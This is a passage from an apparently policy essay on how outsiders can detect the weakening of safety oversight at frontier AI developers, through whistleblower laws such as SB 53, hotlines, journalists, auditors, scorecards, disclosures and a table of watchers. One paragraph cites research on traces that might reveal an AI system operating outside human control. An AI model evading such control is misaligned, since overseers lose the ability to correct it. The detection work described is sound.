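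Employees also responded to incentives. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% elsewhere. But 82% of the whistleblowers whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

Capture would probably be harder to expose than fraud. It may not take money from anyone, so there may be no reward for reporting it and no victim with a reason to sue. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but only when someone has broken securities law. An employee might qualify by showing that a listed developer had lied to investors about its board's powers, but not by showing that the chief executive had lawfully weakened the board.

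Internal hotlines offer another source of evidence. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million internal reports by employees of American companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. According to Welch's summary of the research, companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

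A hotline that receives no reports may therefore be a bad sign, because staff may not trust it. But the researchers found only an association, and well-run companies may be better at encouraging reports. A sudden fall in reports at a developer would be more worrying than a low number, especially after the developer had dismissed someone for speaking out.

SB 53 now bars AI developers from punishing some of their staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

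SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They would probably not cover an accountant who noticed that a safety team's budget had disappeared. Other staff can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but leaders can often weaken a check without breaking the law. Neither SB 53's special protections nor the company's own reporting channel covers talking to a journalist.

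SB 53 also creates a direct route to the board. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. An employee worried about the chief executive should therefore accuse that person explicitly, because the chief executive may otherwise receive the report.

From 2027, the attorney general must publish annual anonymised totals of the whistleblower reports it reviews. These totals will combine all developers, so readers won't be able to tell which company's staff have stopped reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes similar confidential channels and protections in the Illinois law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

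Several groups help people who are unsure whether or how to speak up. The AI Whistleblower Initiative lets AI staff put questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. Psst, a nonprofit, lets people deposit what they know in a digital safe and looks for others who have reported the same thing. This matching is especially useful when capture is gradual, because each employee may have seen only one harmless-looking step.

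Journalists have broken many of the stories about OpenAI, including those about its exit agreements and the Superalignment team's shortage of compute. They can publish within days of receiving a document, but they cannot force anyone to provide one. The most important facts about OpenAI's old board took years to emerge. Sources may also have grudges, and some publishers earn money from AI developers, as The Atlantic does under a 2024 agreement with OpenAI. The Atlantic still published David Robinson's criticism of the company, but readers should know about such deals.

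### Auditors, scorecards and open sources

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop standards for auditing frontier developers. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing to evidence strong enough for rival countries to rely on. An audit at the higher levels could examine governance and internal use as well as the models. AVERI does not carry out such audits itself and cannot make a developer accept one.

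The Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators, including some on governance, whistleblowing policies and safety frameworks. No company scored above a C+. The index is useful for comparing rules and finding gaps, but its reviewers depend on public documents and companies' survey answers, so a developer could keep its grade after its safety committee had become a formality. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, so observers should look at the evidence for each grade, not just the grade.

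The Midas Project's Watchtower remains the best public source on changes to safety policies, while METR and similar evaluators see more of the companies' internal records.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) explores a different approach, open-source intelligence, which means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can lawfully obtain. Based on the literature and 14 expert interviews, it lists 12 traces that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control. Most are traces of AI behaviour, such as transcripts that users have shared online. The one most relevant to capture is a set of procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings that could show an institution drifting. The paper rates this as highly feasible to collect but only of medium value.

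The same methods could help detect capture. An observer might track job advertisements for safety staff or the number of employees named on safety papers, neither of which requires permission. However, Bollinger and colleagues accept that many of the most revealing traces are private and that nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case. They also want long-term funding from outside the AI industry, since a watchdog that depends on developers' money could lose it after an unwelcome report.

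Their paper also points to an easily overlooked group of watchers, the few cloud companies that handle much of the work of advanced AI agents. These companies can see traffic and bills that the public can't. A cloud company might notice a sudden rise in a developer's use of compute, but it could not easily tell safety research from product work. It might also have invested in the developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and have good commercial reasons to stay quiet.

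### The blind spot

Outsiders have the least evidence about what oversight teams receive and what management tells the board. Both can get worse without a public announcement, a new document or a resignation, and both may be among the first checks to weaken.

Some fairly simple disclosures would help:

- **Resources.** Each quarter, a developer could publish safety's share of research compute under a fixed definition, and the share of compute requests it refused from safety teams and from comparable teams.
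- **Briefings.** For each major release, it could publish the dates when testing ended, when directors received the results and when they voted. It could add how many private meetings directors had held with safety staff since the last release.
- **Decisions.** It could publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.
- **Departures.** It could announce within four business days that a safety leader had left and say who now did the job.

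Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a way to protect the sensitive details. A developer would keep a record of each important decision, covering the evidence, the objections, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened next. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary naming the person responsible but not the people who objected. One company could start publishing summaries without waiting for its competitors. Later, a contract and then a law could give the supervisor real power.

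Developers would object that competitors could learn from compute figures. That is a good reason to keep totals and individual projects secret, but a percentage published three months late would reveal much less. California already receives confidential summaries about internal use, and lawmakers could require developers to include compute shares and briefing dates in them. The public would then depend on the state to notice a problem, which is a weaker safeguard than publication but better than nobody outside the company knowing.

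Legal risk is a harder objection. It may explain why WilmerHale wrote no report on Altman's dismissal. A duty to keep detailed records could also lead managers to write less down or give directors bad news only in person. Naming one person could create a scapegoat, or make staff avoid any decision that might turn out badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a review should judge how someone decided rather than the outcome, which would be fairer but wouldn't prevent a lawsuit.

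Detailed rules might also become outdated quickly. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a possible strength for this reason. She points to financial accounting as an alternative. There, an expert private body writes the standards and a public regulator oversees that body. A similar body could define "safety compute" for every developer and update the definition as research changes.

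Even good disclosures would be incomplete. A briefing log would show that directors received a report two weeks before a vote, but not that management had removed its most serious finding. Only an auditor's random checks, or staff who had seen both versions and were willing to speak, could reveal that.

### Who can see which signs

The table shows what each watcher can usually see, and how soon. The entries for regulators assume that they use the powers they have.

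| Watcher | Departures | Resources | Board | Testing | Amendments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State regulators under SB 53 and, from 2027, RAISE | Only if someone reports them | Only if someone reports them | Breaches of the published framework, if reported | Summary at each release; internal-use risks about every three months | Safety framework within 30 days |
| California and Delaware attorneys general, for OpenAI | If they investigate | If they investigate | If they investigate | If they investigate | Major governance changes in advance |
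| EU AI Office | Not routinely | On request | On request | Risk report around release | Safety framework within five business days, from signatories |
| Investors in a listed developer | Directors and top executives within four business days | Company totals, each quarter | Attendance yearly; papers after a legal demand | Only what the company publishes | Charter and bylaws within four business days |
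| Staff | Same day | Their own team's, immediately | Only those who prepare or attend briefings | Immediately, if involved | Sometimes before publication |
| Journalists | Often within days | Months or years, through leaks | Often years | Weeks or months, through leaks | Within days, if public |
| External evaluators | Sometimes, through staff contacts | If their access covers it | Rarely | Directly, within agreed limits | Sometimes before publication |
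| Scorecards and policy trackers | Public cases only | Rarely | Formal structure, not briefings | Published results only | Days to months, if public |
| Cloud companies | No | Total use, not safety's share | No | No | No |
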